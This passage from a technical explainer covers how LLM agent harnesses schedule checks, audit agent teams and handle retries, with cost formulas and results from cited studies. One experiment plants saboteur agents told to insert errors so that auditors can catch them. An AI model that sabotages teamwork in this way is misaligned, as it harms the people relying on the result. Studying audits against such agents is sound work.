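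The problem probably does affect CURA, whose agent attempted each task once. Kumar and colleagues could predict failure with an AUROC of 0.69 from only the agent's initial inspection of the computer, before its first action. After the run, the total token count alone gave 0.80 and the full set of signals gave 0.83, a difference that could be due to chance. The monitor must therefore be partly detecting how difficult the task is.

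That can still be useful, depending on what the harness does with the alarm. A hard task is a good reason to call in a stronger model or a person, as CURA does, but not to let the same agent try again, because the next attempt will face the same difficulty.

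## How often to check and at which points

An auditor can run after every step, every few steps, or only at the end. Frequent checks use more tokens and create more chances for false alarms, while rare checks let an error spoil more work before the auditor catches it. For a simple chain of steps, a formula gives the interval that minimizes the combined overhead of checking and lost work. Teams of agents need a different method, because one agent's mistake may affect only some of the others.

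### The cost of checking a chain

In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao and colleagues consider a chain of n steps, each of which depends on the one before and goes wrong with probability ε. The harness checks the work every k steps. If the work passes, the harness saves the state and the agent continues. If it fails, the agent returns to the last saved state and repeats the k steps. A step takes one model call, and a check takes c model calls.

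One attempt at a segment therefore costs k + c. The attempt succeeds only if all k steps are right, which has probability (1 − ε)^k, so the agent needs 1/(1 − ε)^k attempts on average. With n/k segments in the chain, the expected total cost is

T(k) = (n/k)(k + c)(1 − ε)^(−k)

Suppose a chain has 16 steps, each step and each check takes one call, and the error rate per step is 0.049, the rate that Zhao and colleagues measured for GPT-6 Astra. Checking every four steps divides the chain into four segments. Each attempt at a segment takes five calls, and each segment needs 1.22 attempts on average, so the total is 4 × 5 × 1.22, or about 24.4 calls. Checking every step takes 33.6 calls because the harness has to run at least 16 checks. Checking only at the end takes 38.0 because a single error forces the agent to repeat all 16 steps.

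The table gives the expected cost in model calls, rounded, for three prices of a check.

| Steps between checks | Check costs 1 call | Check costs 4 calls | Check costs 16 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 84 | 286 |
| 2 | 27 | 53 | 159 |
| 4 | 24 | 39 | 98 |
| 8 | 27 | 36 | 72 |
| 16 (end only) | 38 | 45 | 71 |

When one check costs as much as running the whole chain, checking only at the end is cheapest, though adding a check halfway through barely raises the total cost. Checking every step costs four times as much as either option.

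To find the best interval, divide the cost by n and take the logarithm:

log(T/n) = log(1 + c/k) + βk, where β = −log(1 − ε)

The first term falls as the interval grows, because each check covers more steps. The second rises, because each failure throws away more work. The sum is lowest where its derivative is zero, which happens when k² + ck = c/β. Solving for k gives

k* = ½(√(c² + 4c/β) − c)

When errors are rare and checks take few calls, k* is close to √(c/ε). In the example, the exact formula gives 4.0, 7.1 and 11.6 steps for the three check sizes, and the square root gives 4.5, 9.0 and 18.1. The last estimate is longer than the chain, so the approximation is unreliable for checks that take many calls. In a short chain, the best interval can also differ from k*. With checks of 16 calls each, an interval of 11 steps would leave five steps that require a separate check, and the total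 would be about 74 calls.

### What moves the best interval

The best interval between checks changes slowly because it depends on the square root of the error rate. If checks take little compute and a new model makes a quarter as many errors, the developer should check about half as often. At one call per check, the best interval is about 9 steps for an error rate of 1% and 31 steps for 0.1%.

Developers rarely know their agent's error rate exactly, but a guess within a factor of two is good enough, at least where the other assumptions hold. In the first column of the table, intervals of two and eight steps are only 8% to 10% worse than the best one.

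The savings are much larger on long tasks. At an error rate of 1%, the 100-step and 200-step tasks described earlier took about 273 and 1,490 steps with a single free check at the end. With a check every ten steps, each taking one call, the totals fall to about 122 and 243. The total then grows only in proportion to the length of the task.

Engineers have used a similar rule since 1974, when J. W. Young worked out how often a long computation should save its state in case the machine failed. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) describes that rule as a balance between time spent on checkpoints and time lost to errors, with the least waste when the two are equal. Young's interval is √2 times as long as the one for agents because, in his model, a failure loses half an interval of work on average, whereas an agent that has made a mistake keeps working until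 the next check and loses the whole interval.

The formula also assumes that a check uses the same resources however many steps it covers. That is reasonable for a test suite, or for a program that compares the current state with a known answer. An auditor that reads every step uses more resources on a longer segment. If its resource use were purely proportional to the number of steps, checking less often would save nothing on checks and would increase the work lost, so the harness should check every step.

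Most auditing models probably fall in between, since each call repeats some fixed instructions and then adds the new steps. Zhao and colleagues show that the formula still works when a check costs v + ηk, if c is replaced by v/(1 + η). With v at one call and η at a quarter of a call per step, the best interval in the example shrinks only from 4.0 to 3.6 steps. The formula doesn't apply to an auditor that rereads the entire run each time, because every check costs more than the last.

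Combining a quick, fallible check with a thorough one can take fewer calls than using the thorough check alone. In one of Zhao and colleagues' calculations, 5% of steps go wrong and a thorough check takes two calls. Used alone, the thorough check should run about every five steps, and the run takes 1.81 calls per step. Adding a quick check after every step, each equivalent to a fifth of a call, means the thorough check can run every 51 steps, and the total falls to 1.41 calls per step.

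### The test on GPT-6 Astra

Zhao and colleagues tested the formula with GPT-6 Astra on their 16-step arithmetic chains. They measured error rates on one set of chains and settled their forecasts before running the model on others. Several consecutive steps in a chain reduce to one multiplication and one addition, so a program could check a segment by combining the constants, computing the correct result and comparing it with the model's.

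In a first experiment, the researchers treated each use of this program as equivalent to 1, 4 or 16 calls. The intervals that required the fewest calls in total were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, as forecast. When each use counted as one call, checking every four steps took 24.2 calls on average, against a forecast of 24.4.

They then compared methods to find the one that used the fewest calls while failing on no more than 10% of chains. The methods included running without checks, voting among several answers, checking each step with the model itself, and redoing rejected segments. They counted each segment check as 0.874 calls, based on the tokens GPT-6 Astra had used for a yes-or-no check. Using a rule fixed in advance, they selected a check every four steps. On 100 new chains, this method failed once and used 25.2 calls per chain, exactly the number forecast, and no other method that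 met the target used fewer. Without checks, the model had completed 51 of 100 chains in a separate set, using about nine fewer calls per chain.

The agreement is slightly weaker than it looks. For a price of 0.874, the formula alone gives 23.8 calls, so the forecast evidently includes costs that the formula leaves out. And if the check were perfect and retries unlimited, no chain would fail.

A more serious limit is that the checking program could have solved the whole chain on its own. The experiment confirms the calculation of checking intervals only for a checker that is always right. An auditor that misses errors or rejects sound work changes both the cost and the result.

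The formula also assumes that errors are equally likely at every step, which wasn't true of these chains. But if the chance of an error at each step always stays between two limits, whatever has happened before and however often the agent has retried, the expected number of calls stays between the formula's values for those limits. With error rates from 2% to 8%, checking every four steps in the example would take between 22 and 28 calls on average. The upper limit doesn't hold if the agent reaches a step it always gets wrong, because it then repeats the same segment forever.

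Zhao and colleagues also had the model check its own work on 70 chains of 16 linked mathematics problems. It reached the correct final answer on all 70 chains when it checked after every problem, on 67 when it worked step by step without checks, and on 65 when it had to solve the whole chain in one call. This is only weak evidence for the checks, because the checked runs also used much shorter prompts and a difference of three chains in 70 could be luck.

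### Voting on every step

For very long runs in which a single error is fatal, checking every step can be the only practical choice. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used language models to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Their system, MAKER, solved the twenty-disc version, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake.

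MAKER gives each move to a separate model call that sees only what it needs for that move. It repeats the call until one answer is a set number of votes ahead of every other, and it throws out answers with warning signs such as a broken format. If a call is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), a required lead of d votes selects the right move with probability

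1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d)

Suppose each call is right 99% of the time. Requiring a lead of three votes leaves about one error per million moves, so a twenty-disc run has roughly a one-in-three chance of being perfect. With a lead of four votes, the chance is about 99%. A few more votes per move therefore greatly reduce errors, provided the calls make their mistakes independently.

Voting needs no separate checker, but every vote on a segment means doing that segment again. The work of checking therefore grows with the number of steps in the segment, and in that case the checkpoint formula gives an interval of one step. Long segments also make agreement harder. If each step is right 99% of the time, an attempt at 100 steps is entirely right only 37% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues conclude that voting becomes infeasible on very long tasks unless the task is cut into small pieces.

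The puzzle suits this method unusually well because its steps were defined in advance and a program could tell whether two answers were the same. An agent repairing software, by contrast, may have several good next steps, and two sound repairs can look completely different.

### Fixed intervals or chosen moments

The checkpoint formula spaces checks evenly because it treats every step alike. In practice, some steps affect whether a run succeeds much more than others, which suggests basing the timing of checks on a step's importance instead of a fixed interval.

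*SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) compared several checking schedules on 500 software repairs, with MiniMax-M2.7 as the agent. In its step-level checks, the agent proposes several commands and a verifier picks one before any of them runs, so there is nothing to roll back. To save effort, a small model first scores the agent's initial proposal, and the agent offers alternatives only if the score is low.

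| When the verifier chooses | Tasks solved | Cost relative to no checks |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| At the end, among three complete runs | 75.9% | 3.50 |
| At every step, using the agent's own model | 75.3% | 3.35 |
| At every step, using a small untrained model | 76.4% | 2.26 |
| At 3.4% of steps, using a small trained model | 77.2% | 1.09 |

The success rates are too close to rank with confidence, since most have a margin of error of about one percentage point, but the costs differ widely. Checking every step more than doubled the cost and improved success little or not at all, while checking a few selected steps added 9%. Some of the saving comes from using a small model, whose running cost the researchers count as zero. But the untrained small model cost only 1.20 times the baseline when it checked selected steps, so most of the saving comes from checking fewer steps.

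The end check did badly partly because the judge was poor. At least one of the three complete runs succeeded on 82.2% of the tasks, so a perfect judge would have reached that score. Having the agent's own model pick the best run barely improved on making no selection. Choosing at the end worked better with a second agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It solved 74.3% of the tasks, the same share as selective checks, but cost 4.19 times the baseline, compared with 1.13 times for selective checks.

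Zou and colleagues had earlier tried a much simpler rule of checking only closeout steps, where the agent is wrapping up its work. With checks at only these steps, which were 4% of the total, the agent solved 76.6% of the tasks at 1.29 times the baseline cost, compared with 76.0% at 2.32 times when every step was checked. Checks at a fixed frequency didn't bring the same benefit. For a developer who can't train a verifier, checking when the agent is about to declare itself finished looks like a good place to start.

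*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that operates a computer. A small model does most of the work, and two even smaller programs decide when it needs help. One looks for signs that the agent is stuck, such as repeated clicks, and hands the next step to a larger model when it finds them. The other looks for milestones, the points where the agent seems to have finished a meaningful part of the task. At a milestone, the larger model receives the task, the steps since the last milestone and screenshots from both points, and judges whether the work still matches what the user wanted. If it doesn't, the larger model takes over.

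The researchers compared triggered checks with calling the larger model every three, five or seven steps, and reported only the best of the three intervals. On OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, triggered checks had a success rate of 58.2% and cost 5 cents per task, compared with 55.1% and 7 cents for the fixed interval. On WebArena, a set of web tasks, triggered checks had a success rate of 58.8% at 21 cents per task, compared with 52.5% at 24 cents. The difference in success on OSWorld could be chance, since it was measured on about 360 tasks, but the difference on WebArena, measured on about 810, probably isn't.

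Wei and colleagues attribute the larger gap on the web to shorter runs. A typical web run lasts only ten or twelve steps, so a check every five or seven steps can easily come before anything important has happened or after the agent has gone wrong. Desktop runs last about 25 steps, so a regular check is more likely to come at a useful point.

The fixed schedule had no detector for stuck agents, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing. Measured against labels from a stronger model, the milestone detector found 65% of the milestones, and 59% of the points it picked matched the labels. Even approximate milestones seem to be better places for a check than arbitrary steps.

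In tests of step-by-step reasoning, *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that the best interval between checks depends on the model, its verifier and the available compute. On AIME, a set of hard competition math problems, checking less often tended to work better than checking every step when the compute budget was medium or large.

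Developers should also compare a schedule of checks with spending more on the agent itself. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) compares the two on single answers to mathematics problems. Checking every answer turned some right answers into wrong ones, which selective checking avoided. But a larger token budget for the first attempt could still cost less overall than either kind of checking.

### Placing checks in a team of agents

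An error in a chain can affect everything after it, but agents in a team often work side by side, so one agent's mistake may leave much of the others' work intact. *Dependency-Aware Rollback and Checkpoint-Restart for Distributed Task-Based Runtimes* (2017) discusses the same problem in ordinary distributed computing. The classical rule assumes evenly spaced checkpoints and a return to the last one, but a system that tracks dependencies can restart only the affected tasks. According to the paper, it is an open question whether the rule still gives the right interval for such a system.

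In BRA-Audit, the method Wang and colleagues designed for teams of agents, the developer sets the share of outputs to audit instead of an interval between checks. The method then selects which outputs to audit. It represents the run as a dependency graph, in which every message, tool result or intermediate answer is a point, with an arrow to each later output that used it.

Each output's weight is its downstream reach multiplied by the number of rounds since the agent that produced it was last audited. The reach counts the output itself and everything later that depends on it. A result that half the team relies on therefore weighs a lot if its agent hasn't been audited for many rounds.

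The method then measures how much unchecked material each output depends on. It traces the arrows backwards from the output, stopping at any audited arrow, and adds up the weights along the way. The sum over all outputs is the total exposure, and a good audit point lowers it a lot.

Suppose five agents work in a row, each using the result of the one before, and none has been audited for one round. Their outputs have weights of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Without audits, the exposures are 5, 9, 12, 14 and 15, for a total of 55. An audit removes the weight accumulated up to that point from the exposure of every later output, so the total falls by that weight multiplied by the number of later outputs.

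| Audited output | Accumulated weight | Later outputs | Exposure removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Second | 9 | 3 | 27 |
| Third | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| Fourth | 14 | 1 | 14 |
| Fifth | 15 | 0 | 0 |

BRA-Audit selects the second output to audit. Auditing the first would protect more of the later work but cover less unchecked material, while auditing the fourth would cover a lot of unchecked material but come too late to protect much of the later work.

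If the budget allows another audit, the method recalculates and again picks the output whose audit would remove the most. This greedy procedure is fast but doesn't always find the best combination. In the example, it adds the third output for a total reduction of 33, whereas auditing the first and third would have removed 34.

When the graph branches, an audit helps only on paths that pass through the audited output. If two agents both use a faulty search result and only one of their reports is audited, the fault can still reach the final answer through the other report. The measure gives no value to auditing the last output because no later output depends on it. BRA-Audit therefore uses a separate rule to include the agent that produces the final result.

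Before each round, the method places its audit points using the graph from the rounds so far. At each point, an auditor reads the part of the run since the previous audit points. If that part passes, later agents can trust its output. If it fails, the harness blocks the output and has the affected part redone and audited again. Closer audit points leave less for the auditor to read and less to redo.

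### What the audit budget buys

Wang and colleagues tried different budgets on two kinds of task. The first used 150 logic questions from BIG-Bench Hard, adapted for teams of agents. In the second, agents developed research ideas together. A fifth of the agents had instructions to insert errors. The table gives the scores and the tokens, in thousands, used for audits and redoing rejected work.

| Share audited | Logic score | Audit | Redoing | Research score | Audit | Redoing |
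|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.760 | 0.74 | 2.84 | 0.757 | 2.24 | 13.14 |
| 40% | 0.860 | 2.09 | 1.81 | 0.902 | 5.82 | 9.38 |
| 60% | 0.873 | 3.91 | 1.35 | 0.906 | 9.11 | 7.17 |
| 100% | 0.893 | 5.57 | 0.94 | 0.897 | 11.13 | 5.64 |

More audits mean less work to redo, as in the checkpoint formula, but the extra audits usually use more tokens than they save. The exception is the step from a 20% to a 40% budget on the research task, where redoing takes 3,760 fewer tokens and auditing takes 3,580 more. Total token use, including the agents' own work, still rises at every step, from 6,900 to 11,310 on the logic questions and from 33,200 to 46,800 on the research task. A developer who looked only at tokens would choose the smallest budget. The reason to choose a larger one is the score, which jumps between 20% and 40% and then almost levels off. The checkpoint formula has no such trade-off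 because it assumes that the harness checks every segment and catches every error.

Which outputs were audited mattered about as much as how many. With 40% of outputs audited at random, the logic score was 0.820 and the research score 0.821. Choosing the audit points with BRA-Audit raised these scores to 0.860 and 0.902 and used 2% to 3% more tokens. On both tasks, this gain was larger than the gain from raising the share of outputs audited from 40% to 60%. Both parts of BRA-Audit's weight, the time since the last audit and downstream reach, contributed. On AgentsNet, the set of coordination problems on which corrupted teams had scored 0.44, BRA-Audit scored 0.82. Its score was 0.76 when it ignored the time since the last audit and 0.79 when it ignored downstream reach.

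BRA-Audit matched the uncorrupted teams and came close to PeerGuard, using 17% fewer tokens than PeerGuard did. It still used 54,500 tokens on average, about twice as many as an uncorrupted team without audits.

The auditors also interrupted sound work. On uncorrupted runs, they raised no false alarms when they audited 20% of the outputs. They wrongly flagged 4.7% of the logic runs and 6% of the research runs when they audited 40%, and 12% and 16% when they audited every output. This increase is expected, because each additional check is another chance for a false alarm. These false alarms may help explain why auditing every output gave a slightly lower research score than auditing 60%, though that difference is small enough to be noise.

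Wang and colleagues argue that a single audit at the end would mean reading a long record and redoing more work. They may be right, but their results tables include no team audited only at the end, so the experiments don't measure how much the earlier audits add. The planted errors also make frequent audits look more useful than they would be for an ordinary team. Few real teams have one agent in five working against the task, and when mistakes are rarer, each audit finds fewer of them and a larger share of the alarms is false. The best budget for an ordinary team is therefore probably below 40%.

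## Retrying after a failed check

The checkpoint formula assumes unlimited retries and a perfect check, but real harnesses limit the number of attempts and checkers make mistakes. The value of a retry therefore depends on the checker's errors, whether the agent can do the task, and what it learns from the failure.

### The retry loop

An inspector in aiXplain's toolkit can check an agent's answer and, if the check fails, run the agent again with the inspector's critique as guidance. The inspector then checks the new answer. The developer sets the maximum number of retries and decides whether the run stops or continues if the answer still fails after the last retry.

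In one example, an agent writes a customer service reply that must address the customer as John. It gets two retries, and the run continues even if the name is still missing. aiXplain recommends setting a low retry limit and stopping the run if a mandatory rule is still unmet after the last retry. Without a limit, some loops would never end because the check is too strict or the agent can't satisfy it.

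Some failures don't call for a retry. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) sorts failed tool calls by what the agent should do next. If a server is temporarily unavailable, the agent can repeat the same call. If a required argument is empty, it has to correct the call. If the agent lacks permission, it should stop and tell the user. Other errors, such as a missing file, have no single right response. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) points out that a retry after a timeout can repeat an action that already succeeded.

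Agents often fail to retry a call after a temporary error. Woo and colleagues gave six open models such an error as an ordinary tool result. Five of them repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of those five never did. The researchers then added a note that described the failure and the right response. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberate tool failures, the note raised success on visible errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference on a second benchmark.

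Several toolkits have their own ways of handling failed calls. Google's, for example, can retry a tool up to three times with added guidance. Woo and colleagues surveyed these features in October 2026 and found no controlled evaluation of any of them.

### Blind retries, critiques and other models

A blind retry repeats the original request and relies on the model's randomness to produce something different. A retry with a critique adds an explanation of what went wrong to the request. A harness can also give the task to another model, usually a stronger and more expensive one, which may not make the same mistake.

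Some second attempts succeed by luck, so researchers have to compare critiques with blind retries to measure what a critique adds. Aphale and Singh (2026) made this comparison in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, using a small open model that writes programs for a simulated robot arm. They allowed five retries for each of 252 failed attempts to lift or stack cubes, resetting the scene every time.

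| What the model received for each retry | Failures solved within five retries |
|---|---|
| The original request only | 68.3% |
| Advice for the type of failure detected | 85.3% |
| Advice for a different type of failure | 86.1% |
| The same advice for the task every time | 86.1% |
| The failed program, with advice and a request to edit it | 21.4% |

The advice came from a fixed list of instructions, such as grasping an object at its centre. It clearly helped, but advice about a different failure helped about as much. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from general guidance about the task, which a developer could provide before the first attempt. In a separate test on 700 scenes, Aphale and Singh provided such guidance before the first attempt and also reworded the request. Success on the first attempt rose from 19.3% to 36.9%, and this method used the fewest tokens per solved task.

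Unsuitable advice can be worse than none. In a task where the arm had to grip a nut by its rim, advice to grasp the centre lowered recovery from 97.5% to 82.5%. The benefit of advice may also shrink with stronger models. A 32-billion-parameter version of the model recovered from the same 52 of 55 failures with or without advice.

The poor result for editing suggests that a failed attempt can mislead the next one. *Not All Tokens Are Equal* (Fu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect when a stronger model took over. Given 23 arithmetic problems that a small model had got wrong, GPT-4o solved 17 from a clean prompt, but only nine when the prompt included the small model's failed reasoning. The failed reasoning didn't help on any problem, though the sample is small and GPT-4o is an old model.

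Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, describes this effect with a simple model. The first attempt succeeds with probability p₀. Each later attempt, with a failure still in the context, succeeds with a lower probability p₁. The chance of success within K attempts is

1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K−1)

Yang fits this formula to a coding agent that solved 76.1% of its tasks in one attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts had been independent, the agent would have solved 98.6% within three. The formula gives the observed 81.2% if p₁ is 11.3%. This is weak evidence, because Yang chose two numbers to match two results, and hard tasks could produce the same pattern. Another agent, which started afresh on each attempt, solved 33.2% of its tasks in one attempt and 49.5% within five, compared with the 86.7% expected from independent attempts. Yang attributes that gap to the difficulty of the tasks.

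With tool calls, the agent needs to know what it has already tried. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 300 points in an agent's runs and removed the latest tool call and its result from the history. The agent then repeated that call in 48.8% of samples, compared with 3.3% when the record was left in. Woo and colleagues also saw a severe failure to stop in Llama models when they removed the failed call from the conversation. It therefore seems sensible to keep a record of the agent's attempts and their results but leave out the reasoning behind them. This is an inference from separate experiments, and Woo and colleagues found that the best arrangement varies between models.

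### What an imperfect checker lets through

Zhao and colleagues, who derived the checkpoint formula, also modeled retries with a checker that makes mistakes. In their model, each attempt at a step is wrong with probability ε. The checker accepts wrong work with probability p_a and rejects correct work with probability p_r, and the agent retries until the checker accepts.

An attempt is right and passes with probability (1 − ε)(1 − p_r). It is wrong and passes with probability εp_a. Otherwise the checker rejects it and the agent starts over. The share of accepted work that is wrong is therefore

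q = εp_a / (εp_a + (1 − ε)(1 − p_r))

The denominator is the probability that an attempt passes, so the agent needs 1 divided by the denominator attempts on average.

Suppose an agent gets a step wrong with probability ε = 0.2, and the checker accepts a wrong result with probability p_a = 0.3 and rejects a right one with probability p_r = 0.1. Out of 100 attempts, 72 are right and pass, six are wrong and pass, and the checker rejects 22. Retrying until a result passes lowers the error rate per step from 0.2 to 6/78, or 0.077, and takes an average of 1.28 attempts per step. A run of ten steps then succeeds 45% of the time instead of 11%.

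With a second, independent check that has the same error rates, q falls to 0.027 and the ten-step run succeeds 76% of the time. The agent needs 1.50 attempts per step, because the two checks together reject 19% of correct work. If every attempt and every check takes one model call, the run uses about 45 calls, compared with 26 with a single check. Skipping the second check whenever the first rejects the work reduces this to about 42.

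For t independent checks, the law is simpler in terms of odds:

q/(1 − q) = ε/(1 − ε) × (p_a/(1 − p_r))^t

In the example, each check divides the odds of an error by three. If a checker accepts wrong work as often as right work, p_a equals 1 − p_r, and the odds stay the same however many checks the harness runs.

How much a second check helps depends on how independent it is of the first. If it makes the same decisions, the error rate q stays at 0.077. A second check can also make things worse. Suppose it misses the same errors as the first but independently rejects a tenth of the right work. Out of 100 attempts, 64.8 right ones and 6 wrong ones now pass, so q rises to 0.085 and the run succeeds only 41% of the time.

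Language models that act as judges share many mistakes. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) analysed the verdicts of eight such judges on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single one raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of science questions, however, using nine verdicts raised the success rate by between 1.2 and 4.8 percentage points. A developer therefore has to test whether more judges help on the task at hand.

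The law also assumes unlimited retries. If the harness allows three attempts and keeps the last one when the checker rejects them all, 8.3% of steps in the example are wrong instead of 7.7%. The ten-step run then succeeds 42% of the time, so three attempts provide most of the benefit of unlimited retries.

If the harness instead stops the run after three rejections, about 40% of runs finish correctly and 10% stop. The share that deliver a wrong result falls from 58% to 49%. Stopping is the better setting when a wrong result does more harm than no result.

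### Why more attempts can let through more wrong work

In practice, an agent solves easy tasks quickly and spends its later attempts mostly on hard ones, where a larger share of the work that passes the check is wrong. The law does not account for this because it gives every attempt the same chance of being right.

Suppose an agent has 50 easy tasks, which it gets right on 90% of attempts, and 50 hard tasks, which it gets right on 10% of attempts. With the checker from the previous example, the expected results, rounded, are as follows.

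| Attempts allowed | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Share of accepted work that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 15 | 25% |
| 2 | 54 | 24 | 31% |
| 3 | 57 | 29 | 34% |
| No limit | 61 | 39 | 39% |

After the first attempt, eight easy tasks and 32 hard ones remain. The second attempt adds about nine right results and nine wrong ones, and the third adds about three right and six wrong. If a wrong result does as much harm as a right one does good, the developer should stop after two attempts, even if attempts cost nothing.

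Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed this effect with real programs. Models retried short programming problems until a program passed the benchmark's tests, and the researchers then ran more thorough tests. The more attempts they allowed, the larger the share of accepted programs that were wrong. If a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared. If the harm was great enough, it was best not to attempt the problems at all.

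They also found that some weak models could not match GPT-4o with any number of retries. The programs that the checker accepted from these models were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts. The models are old now, but the argument applies to any agent whose checker accepts some wrong work.

Iyengar's more recent analysis, which also uses older models, shows how much task difficulty limits what retries can achieve. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved a typical problem in one mathematics set 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one right answer to 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Another model Iyengar examined struggled with mostly the same problems.

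A stronger agent makes fewer errors, but its errors can be harder to catch. On one set of programming problems, the tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. This is consistent with Stroebl and colleagues, because weak models write so many more wrong programs that more of their accepted work is still wrong. However, developers should measure p_a again when they change the agent's model.

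The checker should be stricter when the agent has more attempts. In Iyengar's data, an agent that repaired software solved 32.5% of problems with a single unchecked attempt. When a language model could reject the repair, the rate fell to 25.1%, because the agent could not try again after the model rejected a correct repair. Iyengar's planning method used no check for one attempt, a lenient check for two, and a stricter one for four or more. The scoring counts a rejected repair and a wrong one as equally bad, so a strict check might still be worthwhile where a wrong repair could do damage.

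### Self-correction

A model can also check and revise its own work without a second model or a test. In 2023, researchers reported that models often failed to improve their reasoning this way without outside feedback, as *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) recounts. Sometimes the revision turned a right answer into a wrong one, according to *CyberCorrect* (2026).

If a model checks its own work and accepts 90% of its mistakes but rejects 10% of its right answers, the imperfect-checker law gives q = ε. Its accepted work is no more reliable than before, though it makes 11% more attempts and has to check each one.

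Later results are mixed. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports significant benchmark gains both with and without outside resources, though the gains were steadier with them. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* argues that the result depends on the task, and that models may be able to judge whether an answer meets explicit constraints. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that small models, including those trained to reason, still fail to improve their own answers. Researchers have also begun to train models to correct themselves, and *FBOS-RL* (2026) gives the SCoRe method as an example.

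Reflecting on a failure before retrying does not seem to help agents, at least for small models. In an earlier round of Aphale and Singh's robot experiments, the model wrote a critique of its failed program and the execution log before each retry. It recovered from 56.0% of the failures, fewer than with blind retries. When Chen and colleagues had an agent reflect on its work when it got stuck, its success rate went from 25.1% to 24.3%.

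Stronger models may do better. GPT-6 Astra made no errors in Zhao and colleagues' self-checked mathematics chains, though its advantage could be due to chance. The 2023 finding is therefore too broad a rule for 2026. But a developer who relies on self-correction should first compare it with blind retries that use the same number of tokens. A test result or a tool's error message is usually safer evidence than the model's assessment of its own work.

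### What retries cost

Fu and colleagues measured how many tokens retries add when a model may try up to five times and stops at the first right answer. On questions that required several facts, a small model used 4.25 times as many tokens as a single call but got only 21.4% of the answers right. GPT-4o used 2.92 times as many and got 53.0% right. On school arithmetic, the models they tested used 1.31 to 1.42 times as many tokens as a single call.

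On 200 of the harder arithmetic problems, the small model solved about 75% on the first attempt and failed all five attempts on the rest. Nearly all the tokens spent on retries therefore went to problems it never solved. A limit of two attempts would have saved most of those tokens and lost almost no correct answers.

The extra tokens from retries can add little to the bill when a small model generates them. On the price scale in the same study, one call to GPT-4o costs as much as 52 calls to the small model, so five failed attempts by the small model before GPT-4o takes over would add only about a tenth to the price. The user would wait longer, though. Each retry can't start until the previous check finishes, so five attempts take roughly five times as long as one.

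Good guidance can save more tokens than it uses by reducing the number of attempts. In Aphale and Singh's experiments, retries with fixed advice used fewer tokens in total than blind retries. With a budget of 2,000 tokens per failure, their recovery rate was 15.9 percentage points higher. Retries with critiques that the model wrote itself took more time and more generated tokens than blind retries, and solved fewer tasks.

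Agents also waste effort on loops, which Chen and colleagues define as repeated tool calls that return the same result as before. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, took an average of 10.5 more actions and used 11,000 more tokens in runs with a loop than in runs without one. Across six models, 59.5% of runs with loops failed, compared with 33.4% of the others. The gap was wider for the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, which failed in 48% of runs with loops and 12% of the others. Hard tasks may explain some of the difference, since they can cause both loops and failures.

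Loops become more common when the harness summarises a run's history to save space. Qwen3-8B looped on 29.0% of tasks with the full history and on 57.3% with summaries. Repeating work in these loops can use up some of the tokens that the summaries saved.

A simple rule can detect loops. OpenHands, for example, marks an agent as stuck when the same action returns the same result four times in a row. Comparing the results matters, because an agent may have a good reason to repeat a call, such as checking whether a job has finished.

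Blocking repeated calls doesn't necessarily get an agent out of a loop. Chen and colleagues tried a blocker that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result. On about 70% of tasks, Qwen3-8B still proposed calls it had already made, and its success rate barely changed. Training the model to prefer the action that had eventually ended a loop worked much better, cutting the share of tasks with loops to 6.1% and the average number of steps from 15.0 to 4.7. The success rate stayed about the same, so the training mainly saved steps, but for the larger Qwen3-32B, success also rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

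Agents also waste calls that are not exact repeats. *CARE-PO* (2026) examined 221 runs by two open models on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. In 82.8% of the runs, the agent made at least one call that it could have left out or merged with another. Overall, 68.0% of the calls were unnecessary for the evidence behind the answer. These included aimless searches and checks of facts already confirmed, as well as retries. When an agent repeated itself at the end of a run, it often continued until it reached the limit on calls and could not answer.

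Some agent programs have no effective limit on how long they can loop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) found 68 such failures in real agent software. In one, a planner asked the model for a plan until it got a valid one, so the loop could run indefinitely if the model kept returning malformed plans. In 95.6% of the cases, the loop could use up the budget for model calls.

Capping retries alone doesn't prevent this, because a single attempt may contain many calls and the retries of several agents can multiply. If an agent may try a task three times, and each attempt calls a second agent that may also try three times, the second agent can run nine times. So a developer also needs to limit the whole run, for example with the caps on cost, time and steps that aiXplain offers.

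## Returning to a checkpoint

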